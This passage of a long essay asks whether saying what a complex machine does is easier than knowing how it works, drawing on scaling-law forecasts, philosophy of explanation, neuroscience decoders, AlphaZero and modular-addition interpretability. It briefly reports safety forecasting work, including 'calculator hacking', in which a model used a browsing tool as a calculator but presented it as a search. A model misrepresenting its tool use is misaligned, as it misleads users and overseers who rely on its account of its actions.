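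Other results are much less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the other 28, performance worsened as loss fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up also mattered. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

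The two findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used one consistent training recipe and left out models that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. Their formula can therefore forecast an ability that has already begun to appear, but not a sudden jump from small models that all still score at chance.

Forecasters can do better by using more information about behaviour. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores on 66 tasks from the first 20% of its training run. The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula, even though the formula was given the model's true later loss. The formula's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones. The network is weaker evidence for Dijkstra's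 version than it may seem, because Dijkstra compared two descriptions, and the network is a predictor with 19.5 million weights that nobody can sum up in a sentence.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) instead asked general-purpose language models to forecast individual runs. They didn't consistently beat the rule that the latest score will stay the same. Where progress had stalled, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted further gains 81% of the time and Claude Opus 5 85% of the time. Replacing the description of a run's setup with one from a run on a different task made no measurable difference to the errors. The models evidently got little from knowing how the run worked, although a better forecaster might have got more.

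Most of these forecasts cover a modest increase in scale. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), for example, extrapolates to about four times the computation. OpenAI's 2023 forecast for GPT-4 covered a much larger increase. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from models with about a thousandth of the computation. But success on some individual problems didn't rise steadily with scale.

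An outsider who wants to make such forecasts for the most advanced models also lacks data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found no estimate of training computation for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every 2026 release it examined. Only seven systems had both such an estimate and a time horizon from the evaluator METR. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. A company's engineers may find it easy to forecast their models' typical results while the public lacks the data to try.

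### Is the ease an illusion?

Mayer suspected that it only seems easy to say what a complicated machine does. People build machines to produce effects they care about, and they already have words for those effects. If someone asks what a video game program does, a natural answer is "It creates the world that I see on the screen." This sounds complete because the listener already knows about worlds and screens.

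But the same sentence is true of thousands of games, and it won't help anyone predict what happens when a player walks into an untested corner of the map. Statements of purpose are often short because they leave nearly everything out, so Mayer is right that they are poor evidence for Dijkstra's version.

The objection is weaker against the gas law, which gives exact figures for something that nobody built. It still partly applies, because people first had to develop concepts such as temperature. Reliable thermometers date only from the eighteenth century, even though temperature now seems an obvious thing to ask about. Stating what a gas does became easy after that work, so a fair comparison with the effort of finding out how gases work should count the work too. In von Neumann's example of visual analogy, people have the word but still lack an exact definition.

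The automata give some idea of how much depends on the observer. With blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a two-valued coarse version for about a third of the 256 rules. They also tried automata with the same number of values as those blocks but with random rule tables, and only about one attempt in 16 million succeeded. If finding a coarse version depended only on the observer's choice of concepts, it should have been just as easy for the random tables. They concluded that the automaton determines which coarse descriptions are possible and the observer chooses among them.

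Mayer also suggested that a program may be complicated only because its makers haven't found the right method. A program could add up the whole numbers from 1 to n using a long list of special cases, or it could use the formula n(n + 1)/2. The description "it adds up the numbers" is much shorter than the list but no shorter than the formula. Nobody knows whether large neural networks have similarly short equivalents. If they do, some of the apparent advantage of describing what a network does, rather than how it works, could disappear.

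### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had an explanation for why short descriptions of machines predict so much. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as its designer intended, so you can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. From the intentional stance, you treat it as having beliefs and goals and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given them. One of Dennett's main examples was a chess computer. Its program is too complicated for a player to follow during a game, so the player looks for the best move and expects the computer to make it.

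Yudkowsky's airport prediction takes the intentional stance. Mayer's answer about the video game takes the design stance, with very little detail about the design. Both stances work because selection has already eliminated most of the ways the thing could have behaved, so anyone who knows what it was selected to do can predict its behavior without knowing how it works. The clock's makers would have rejected a design that didn't ring, and a chess program's developers keep changes that help it win and drop those that make it lose.

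In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that this is more than a convenient way of talking. He used the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid, in which a small shape called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that it will be 25 cells further along after 100 steps, without calculating any cells. The prediction will be wrong if the glider runs into something, but Dennett accepted such errors in exchange for a much quicker prediction.

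A thermostat shows how the intentional and design stances can fail. The intentional stance treats it as wanting to keep the room at 20°C, so you would expect it to leave the heating on in a freezing room. But if you hold a lit match beside it, it will switch the heating off. This is easy to predict from the design stance, because the thermostat responds to the temperature of its own sensor. If its switch has rusted shut, the design stance fails too, and you have to examine the metal. In both cases, an unusual condition forces the forecaster to learn more about how the thermostat works.

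### Typical results and rare ones

Dijkstra's version is true of many complicated machines if "what it does" means their typical results under familiar conditions. It is trivially true of most machines if it means their purpose. It is false if it means their exact response to every input. Knowing AlphaZero's rating, for example, doesn't help anyone predict its next move. For neural networks, the version is more convincing if "how it works" means the learned algorithm, because engineers already have the architecture and the weights.

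A short description of a machine's typical results treats many different situations as the same. For example, a lit match makes no difference to a forecast of a room's temperature until someone holds it next to the thermostat's sensor. The details that the description leaves out rarely matter on ordinary inputs, so testing it on those inputs won't expose the problem. They are most likely to matter on rare and unfamiliar inputs.

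OpenAI has had both success and failure in predicting how often its models will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had a new model write one instead. Another model then counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

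This method needs no knowledge of the new model's weights. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Typical behaviour may be easy to predict largely because it changes slowly.

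The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. Even a very large sample of conversations can leave out a detail that the behaviour depends on.

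Even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a one-in-ten chance of including it. If a sample of a million contains no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a million. A service that handles a billion conversations could still have up to about 3,000 failures.

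Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a partial way round this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's replies vary, so a query that usually gets a harmless reply may have a small probability p of getting a bad one. They estimated p for each query in a small test and looked at how the highest values grew with the number of queries. In their formula, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p for the riskiest query by a constant. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has p = 0.001 and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 0.01, −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 3.1, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a p of nearly 0.05.

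Their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar estimates to calculate the chance of getting at least one dangerous query. If one query in 100,000 is dangerous, there is a 63% chance that 100,000 independent queries include at least one dangerous query.

Both methods assume that future queries will be of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those in the test. They can forecast rare inputs of a familiar kind, but not inputs of a new kind. People may start using a more capable model for tasks they never gave the old one, which would make the old conversations the wrong sample. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in new ways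 that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests from those failures.

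## Can someone understand a mechanism without being able to predict it?

OpenAI can estimate how often a new model will misbehave without examining its weights, and DeepMind's engineers built AlphaZero but couldn't predict its moves. A sceptic can deny that the engineers are an example of the Q-gap by defining knowledge of how a mechanism works to include the ability to predict it. By that definition, the engineers didn't yet know how AlphaZero worked.

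If "how it works" means a description sufficient to build or run the program, the sceptic is wrong, because the engineers built and ran it. The sceptic needs a stronger meaning, and the obvious one is understanding. The objection is then that nobody understands a mechanism until they can predict what it does.

### One pattern for explaining and predicting

The most rigorous version of this claim comes from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They held that an explanation is an argument with this structure:

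```
C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ     particular conditions
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ     general laws
------------------------------------------
E                 description of the event
```

E must follow logically from the statements above the line, and the deduction must depend on the laws. The conditions and laws must also be testable and true.

Their first example was a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. It follows that the tube will widen first, which lets the mercury sink, and that the mercury will then warm and climb.

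A prediction has the same structure as an explanation and differs only in timing. You explain an event E when you already know it happened and then find the conditions and laws it follows from, and you predict E when you derive it from them before it happens. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

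Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. It concerns what the premises of an explanation imply, and a person can have all the premises without knowing what they imply, so the thesis helps the sceptic less than it seems to. For the five-state busy beaver, the conditions are a tape of zeros and a table of ten entries, and the rules for running any Turing machine serve as the laws. Together they imply exactly how long the machine will run. Someone who has just read the table has every premise of a perfect explanation, but can't tell whether the machine will ever stop. Even if the symmetry thesis is true, this gap between having the premises and drawing the conclusion remains.

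### Explaining what nobody predicted

Hempel later split the thesis into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven used the theory of evolution to argue against the claim Hempel would later defend. Suppose a valley floods and only the animals that can swim survive. Natural selection explains afterwards why those species survived, but no biologist could have predicted their survival, because nobody knew the flood was coming. Scriven concluded that people can explain the past satisfactorily even when they can't predict the future.

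Hempel answered a similar argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had pointed out that no scientist ever used Darwin's theory to predict a new species. Hempel distinguished the story of evolution, which records that dinosaurs appeared and died out, from the theory of mutation and selection. He thought that the story alone explains nothing, and that the theory can explain an extinction only with many further facts about the animals' surroundings and competitors. But anyone who had known all those facts in advance could also have predicted that the extinction was at least probable. The same answer works for the valley, because the swimmers' survival follows once the flood is included among the conditions.

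Scriven's harder case was paresis, a form of paralysis that develops only in people who have had syphilis, though most people with syphilis never get it. He argued that a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier infection, even though the sensible prediction was that the patient wouldn't get it. Hempel replied that the infection alone doesn't explain the paresis, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes.

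He used skin cancer after strong ultraviolet radiation to suggest how such explanations could be completed. Presumably, some people are sensitive to radiation and others aren't. If a patient develops cancer, that is evidence the patient was sensitive, and the sensitivity and the exposure together explain the illness. If a test for sensitivity had existed, doctors could also have used these two facts to predict the illness.

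Hempel's defence is consistent, but it makes the thesis very hard to refute, because he can call an explanation incomplete whenever it wouldn't have predicted the event. Scientists accept less complete explanations. Cleland, in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, observes that researchers often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful prediction, and that any predictions they make are typically too vague to settle much.

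In Dijkstra's faulty remainder program, by contrast, no condition is missing. A programmer who sees it return 4 instead of 0 can explain the error from the program text in a few minutes. The same programmer may well have read that text earlier without noticing anything wrong, because they had not carried out the deduction.

### Predicting without explaining

The opposite claim, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, has more serious problems. A storm usually follows a sharp fall in a barometer, so the reading is useful for forecasting the storm, but it doesn't explain it. Pushing the needle down wouldn't cause a storm, because a drop in air pressure accounts for both the reading and the storm.

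Hempel considered a similar case in medicine, Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor can use them to predict the fever, but they don't explain it. Hempel suspected that "the spots are always followed by measles" is not a true law, since a small local injection of the virus might produce only the spots. A defender could answer the barometer example in the same way, because pumping some of the air out of a chamber makes a barometer inside it fall.

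That answer doesn't work for the flagpole, an example usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. Light travels in straight lines, so a pole of height h casts a shadow of length

s = h / tan θ

where θ is the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 30°, a ten-metre pole has a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. But the formula works just as well in reverse. From a shadow of 17.3 metres and the same angle, you can deduce that the pole is ten metres tall. This deduction meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Whoever put it up chose the height.

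Hempel discussed the problem using a pendulum. A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth, and we can use the same law to calculate the time from the length or the length from the time. Most people would say that only the first calculation is an explanation, because we can change the length at will and the time changes with it. Hempel doubted that this was a good reason, because we can also change the time at will by changing the length. That reply is weak, since it concedes that we have to change the length to change the time.

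The barometer and flagpole examples support the idea of a Q-gap. A forecaster who uses Elo ratings is like someone reading a barometer. The ratings predict who will win without explaining how either player would win, and changing a player's listed rating wouldn't make the player stronger.

### Recognising consequences without calculating

de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, took a position between the sceptic's and Scriven's. They thought that understanding requires some ability to predict, but not the ability to predict exactly. A theory is intelligible to scientists, on their criterion, if the scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively without doing exact calculations. The idea goes back to the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and Richard Feynman endorsed it.

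In the kinetic theory of gases, molecules fly about and hit the walls of their container. If the gas gets hotter, they move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. A student can see this without knowing the gas law. By contrast, de Regt and Dieks imagined an oracle that always predicts correctly but doesn't reveal how. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) quotes their view that such an oracle would not be a scientific theory, because its users couldn't grasp how it generates its predictions.

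Their criterion gives a sensible result for the double pendulum. A physicist knows without calculating that a hard push will make the arms whirl irregularly, that two almost identical pushes will soon lead to different motions, and that friction will eventually bring the arms to rest. The physicist therefore understands the pendulum, despite being unable to say where the arms will be in a minute. By contrast, someone with the busy beaver's table can carry out any single step without error but has no sense of what the steps will lead to.

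This person might still understand the machine. A review of de Regt's later book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* points out that the criterion is only a sufficient condition for intelligibility, so a theory that doesn't meet it might still be intelligible. Intelligibility also depends on the scientist's skills and background. A specialist who has studied thousands of small Turing machines may see a pattern in a table that looks random to others.

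De Regt's own later view gives the sceptic some support. *Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015) holds that to understand a phenomenon is to be able to use a theory to predict how it will behave. The theory has to be intelligible but needn't be true, so idealised and even fictional models can provide understanding.

### Water in a narrow tube

rime had a similar idea about the picture of water molecules holding hands. A LessWrong slogan, which comes from Yudkowsky, is that beliefs should "pay rent" in anticipated experiences. rime accepted it, but thought that someone who takes no other payment will miss out on general ideas. rime's question about a tube whose walls attract water strongly is a good test of this.

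The picture suggests that the walls will pull the water up, and in a clean glass tube they do. It also takes only a little thought to see that a narrower tube should lift the water higher. If you halve the radius r, the ring where the water touches the wall is half as long, but each centimetre of the column contains only a quarter as much water. The exact height comes from setting the upward pull around the ring equal to the weight of the column:

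2πrγ = πr²hρg, so h = 2γ / (ρgr)

Here γ is the surface tension, h the height of the column, ρ the density of water and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula assumes that the wall attracts water very strongly, as clean glass does. Water climbs about three centimetres in a tube with a radius of half a millimetre, and about thirty centimetres in a tube ten times narrower.

These heights depend on surface tension, but surface tension doesn't determine whether the water rises or sinks. Water has the same surface tension in a tube lined with wax, yet it sinks below the level outside. The picture covers this case too, because wax attracts water only weakly.

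However, this picture is slightly wrong because, taken literally, it suggests that water will climb only if the wall attracts it more strongly than water attracts itself. Half as strongly is enough, if we compare the energy needed to separate equal areas. So a person relying on the picture would be right about glass and wax but could be wrong about a material in between.

rime's defence of vague models therefore concedes more than it has to. The picture does pay rent in anticipated experiences. Its predictions are just coarser than those of a measured surface tension, and they cover more situations. This fits a proposal from Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, that an explanation is a mental tool for generating new predictions. Douglas doesn't want to revive the symmetry thesis, and the tube shows why the proposal doesn't require it. Someone can use the picture to arrive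 at a new prediction even though it doesn't logically imply any exact result.

### Better predictions of the brain, less understanding

Chirimuuta argues that in parts of neuroscience, the models that predict best are not the ones that provide understanding. One of Chirimuuta's two cases is the decoder, a program that uses the activity of neurons in the motor cortex to move a cursor or a robotic arm.

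A decoder from 1986 assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and fires most strongly for it. It added up the preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that were firing faster. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires rapidly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, the arm should move down and a little to the left. A person can work this out without a computer. But the decoder also wrongly assumed that neurons' preferred directions are evenly distributed and that their firing follows a simple cosine curve.

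Later decoders used a statistical method to smooth out noise, though they still assumed a linear relationship between firing and movement. Then researchers trained recurrent neural networks (networks with feedback loops) to link brain activity to intended movements without that assumption. The networks reached targets faster than the linear decoders and were less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons. But the researchers can't say, even roughly, how the firing of a given neuron affects the predicted movement.

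The other case is vision. Simple models, which add up the light falling on different parts of a neuron's field of view, predict the neuron's response to dots and bars fairly well but fail on photographs and films. Neural networks predict responses to both kinds of image well. One network was trained only on recordings of retinal neurons exposed to random flicker, yet it predicted their responses to natural scenes fairly well.

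Chirimuuta expects this trade-off to last. Even if someone wrote out the function such a network computes, it would contain so many terms that a scientist couldn't tell by looking at it what changing one would do. The older models also help explain why neurons might compute one function and not another, for instance because that function encodes natural images efficiently.

Chirimuuta argues, like de Regt, that a false model can still give understanding, because understanding often depends on simplifications that are not literally true. The early decoder partly supports this, since its rough predictions were good enough to move a cursor. But when a simple model fails altogether, as it does with photographs, it is hard to see how it helps anyone understand the neuron's response. The trade-off will be permanent only if the true function has no short description. Chirimuuta makes that plausible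 for these neurons but doesn't extend it to all of science, since some theories in other fields are both accurate and easy to grasp.

### Can a person simulate it?

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a more practical standard for machine-learning models. He calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work out the output by hand in a reasonable time. This makes one kind of prediction the test of whether a model is interpretable.

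People can easily predict the output of a linear model with few inputs. Suppose a model estimates a flat's monthly rent as 200 + 15 × (area in square metres) − 30 × (distance from the centre in kilometres). For a flat of 60 square metres that is 4 kilometres from the centre, the estimate is 980. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, lists other reasons why people find such models easy to understand, among them that the same change in an input always has the same effect. In this model, one more square metre always adds 15 to the rent, regardless of the flat's size or distance from the centre.

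A model's size matters as much as its type. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* quotes Lipton's remark that a very long list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A person who did one multiplication every five seconds without sleeping would need almost 160 years to compute a single output of a network with a billion weights.

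Simulation by hand is still a poor test of understanding. A person can work out the first twenty rows of Wolfram's Rule 30 on squared paper and have no idea what the hundredth will look like. The neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Lipton's. In a passage cited in a draft of Chirimuuta (2018), they wrote that if simulating a detailed brain circuit were the only way to predict behaviour, they would hesitate to say that anyone understood how the behaviour arises. Simulatability shows that a person can run the model, but De Regt and Dieks also require that the person can sometimes tell what it will do without running it.

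### What is left of the gap

An engineer who has AlphaZero's code and weights might want to know which move it will play in a certain position. Under the symmetry thesis, the engineer has everything needed to explain and predict the move except the result of the arithmetic. On this view, the Q-gap is real, but it is a gap in computation, as rime said. By Lipton's standard, the engineer doesn't have an interpretable model, because nobody could do that arithmetic by hand.

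For de Regt and Dieks, the gap is a matter of degree. The engineer can foresee some things without a calculation, such as that AlphaZero will never make an illegal move and will probably punish a blunder. An engineer who could also foresee which kinds of position it misjudges would understand it better. Räz also thinks understanding comes in degrees, and argues that understanding a model requires knowing to some extent what it does. Chirimuuta's cases suggest that the gap can persist in practice even when scientists try to close it, because the accurate model is so complicated that they can grasp only an inaccurate one.

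The sceptic can still call every failure of prediction a sign of incomplete understanding. That is reasonable for AlphaZero, since nobody knows its learned algorithm. But if understanding required predicting the exact response to every input, nobody could understand the universal Turing machine, including Turing, who invented it and proved that no method can predict what it will do on every tape.

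## Does knowing how a neural network is built amount to knowing how it works?

A sceptic can object that rime's AlphaZero example uses "how it works" in two senses. The engineers knew how AlphaZero works only in the sense that they knew the design they wrote. Its skill depends on the algorithm it learned, which they didn't know. The gap would then be between two descriptions of how AlphaZero works, and the example would not be evidence about whether prediction is harder than description.

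Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar distinction using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. A neural network's implementation is the arithmetic with its weights and the chips that perform it. People know essentially everything about the implementation, but they usually don't know the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of a body without understanding the body.

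### What AlphaZero's builders specified

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure explores possible continuations. At each position, it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that have a high probability p, and that have led to good positions so far. The search then outputs its own move probabilities π, based on how often it tried each move.

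AlphaZero played against itself in this way, starting from random weights. After each game, with result z, the training program adjusted the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong estimates of the result. The second, a sum over the moves, penalises giving a low probability to moves the search preferred. The third keeps the weights small. In it, θ stands for all the weights and c is a constant.

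AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. About 5,000 chips generated the games and 64 others trained the network. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

This design contains almost nothing about chess apart from the rules. Silver and colleagues used nearly the same settings for shogi and Go, and trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. One design therefore produced three different learned algorithms, which supports the sceptic's distinction.

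The distinction explains only part of the gap. AlphaZero's engineers wrote its search and understand it completely, but the search examines 80,000 chess positions a second. Even someone who knew exactly how the network judged positions would generally have to carry out the search to find AlphaZero's next move.

### Chess concepts inside the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the network. Each of its 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers for a position. For each layer, they fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to a concept, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. They fitted the sum on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others.

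McGrath and colleagues could predict many concepts more accurately from the network's layers than from the raw description of the board, so the network must have computed something relevant to those concepts. Early in training, its estimate of the result depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important later. But the researchers acknowledged that their method finds only correlations. A layer can contain information about king safety that the network never uses to choose a move.

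Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that people didn't already have. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with others it rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

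v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step, where z is the network's activity in one layer and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. They treated each such list as a candidate concept.

Schut and colleagues next trained an earlier, weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated each candidate concept, and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts didn't distinguish AlphaZero's games from human games well enough.

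Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues reported percentages, which correspond to these scores:

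| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used its bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, then retreated the bishop to a useful square. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to that square. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept at first, and two afterwards.

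The experiment is suggestive but small, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. No comparison group of grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so some of the improvement could have come from general practice at guessing its moves. The test on the weaker network included this comparison, and the network learned more slowly from random positions.

The grandmasters also had to learn the concept from examples, because Schut and colleagues had no rule to give them, only a list of numbers and the positions that fitted it. These studies recovered some of what AlphaZero uses or represents, but not the algorithm that turns a position into a move.

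### A network that adds

Researchers have recovered a whole learned algorithm from much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network was a small transformer with one layer and about 227,000 weights. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

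The algorithm works like a clock face with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, you can add three hours to ten o'clock by turning the hand through another quarter circle, and it ends at one. The network does much the same with sines and cosines:

1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is a frequency, which determines how far around the circle each step of 1 goes.
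2. It combines the two inputs using the school formulas for adding angles:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1, the highest possible value, if c is the right answer.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

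With a = 100 and b = 50, the right answer, 37, scores 1 at each of the five frequencies, for a total of 5 if they count equally. The wrong answer 38 scores about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, very close to the right answer's 1, but that wrong answer scores lower at the other frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The numbers representing the inputs were built almost entirely from six frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. The formula in steps 3 and 4, with a suitable weight for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 units in the network's middle section, 433 closely followed simple combinations of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing the activity of those 433 units with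 these combinations raised the error measure by only 3% and didn't change accuracy.

They also removed parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything except those five reduced its error by 70%. We would expect quite different effects if the account described only a coincidental pattern in the weights.

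### The same answers by other methods

Later work showed that other networks solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some networks used the method above, which the researchers called the Clock. Others, with slightly different designs, used a method called the Pizza.

The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 both make 6, and both midpoints lie on the line from the centre towards 3. The network can therefore determine the sum from the direction of the midpoint. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are different. The network avoids this problem by using several circles with the numbers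 in different orders.

Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart because the Pizza method gives the right answer a weaker score when the inputs are nearly opposite each other. In one network, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in the output scores from a single circle, and the Pizza formula for about 99%. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method at once, and others used more complicated procedures.

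*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract method. That method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave only one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found sines and cosines in a very different kind of network, an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

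These networks fit Dijkstra's version well. "It adds modulo 59" describes what they all do, but finding out how they do it took careful research, and the answer differs between networks. They also complicate the sceptic's objection, which assumes that a network has one learned algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would accept an account of an algorithm only if its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer. By that standard the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, but the remainder method may correctly describe both in less detail.

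### A general AI as readable as quicksort

Mayer hoped that if an AGI were as readable as quicksort, nobody would have to recover a learned algorithm. Its algorithms would stay fixed while it ran, and only its model of the world would change. Engineers could also reject any algorithm that was hard to follow, whereas ordinary training keeps whatever weights perform well.

This plan fits Mayer's view that a program is often complicated because its makers haven't found the general solution. In the addition network, for example, a programmer can replace all 227,000 weights with the expression (a + b) % 113, which always gives the right answer and is easier to understand than the Clock. But general intelligence, unlike addition and sorting, requires a great deal of knowledge about the world.

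A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* asked whether the program's source code would include the fact that tyres are usually black. If it did, programmers would have to write down an enormous number of such facts, and the code would become impossible to follow. If it didn't, the program would have to learn them. The learning program might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a language model that nobody considers transparent.

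Mayer accepted that the system would have to learn its model of the world, and that the model's size would make it hard to read. But engineers who understood the learning procedure could restrict the model's form, much as programmers make code clearer by avoiding instructions that jump to arbitrary places. Mayer thought even an entry like "entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483" would be progress, because researchers don't understand the internal structures of today's networks at all.

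A critic doubted that this would help much, because an image classifier with five million lines of code and a million meaningless variable names seemed only slightly less opaque than one with 100 million weights. Mayer's reply has some force, since programmers have tools for analysing and simplifying code. But those tools don't provide meaningful names for a million variables, so the result would still be far harder to understand than quicksort.

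### Must a good predictor be complex?

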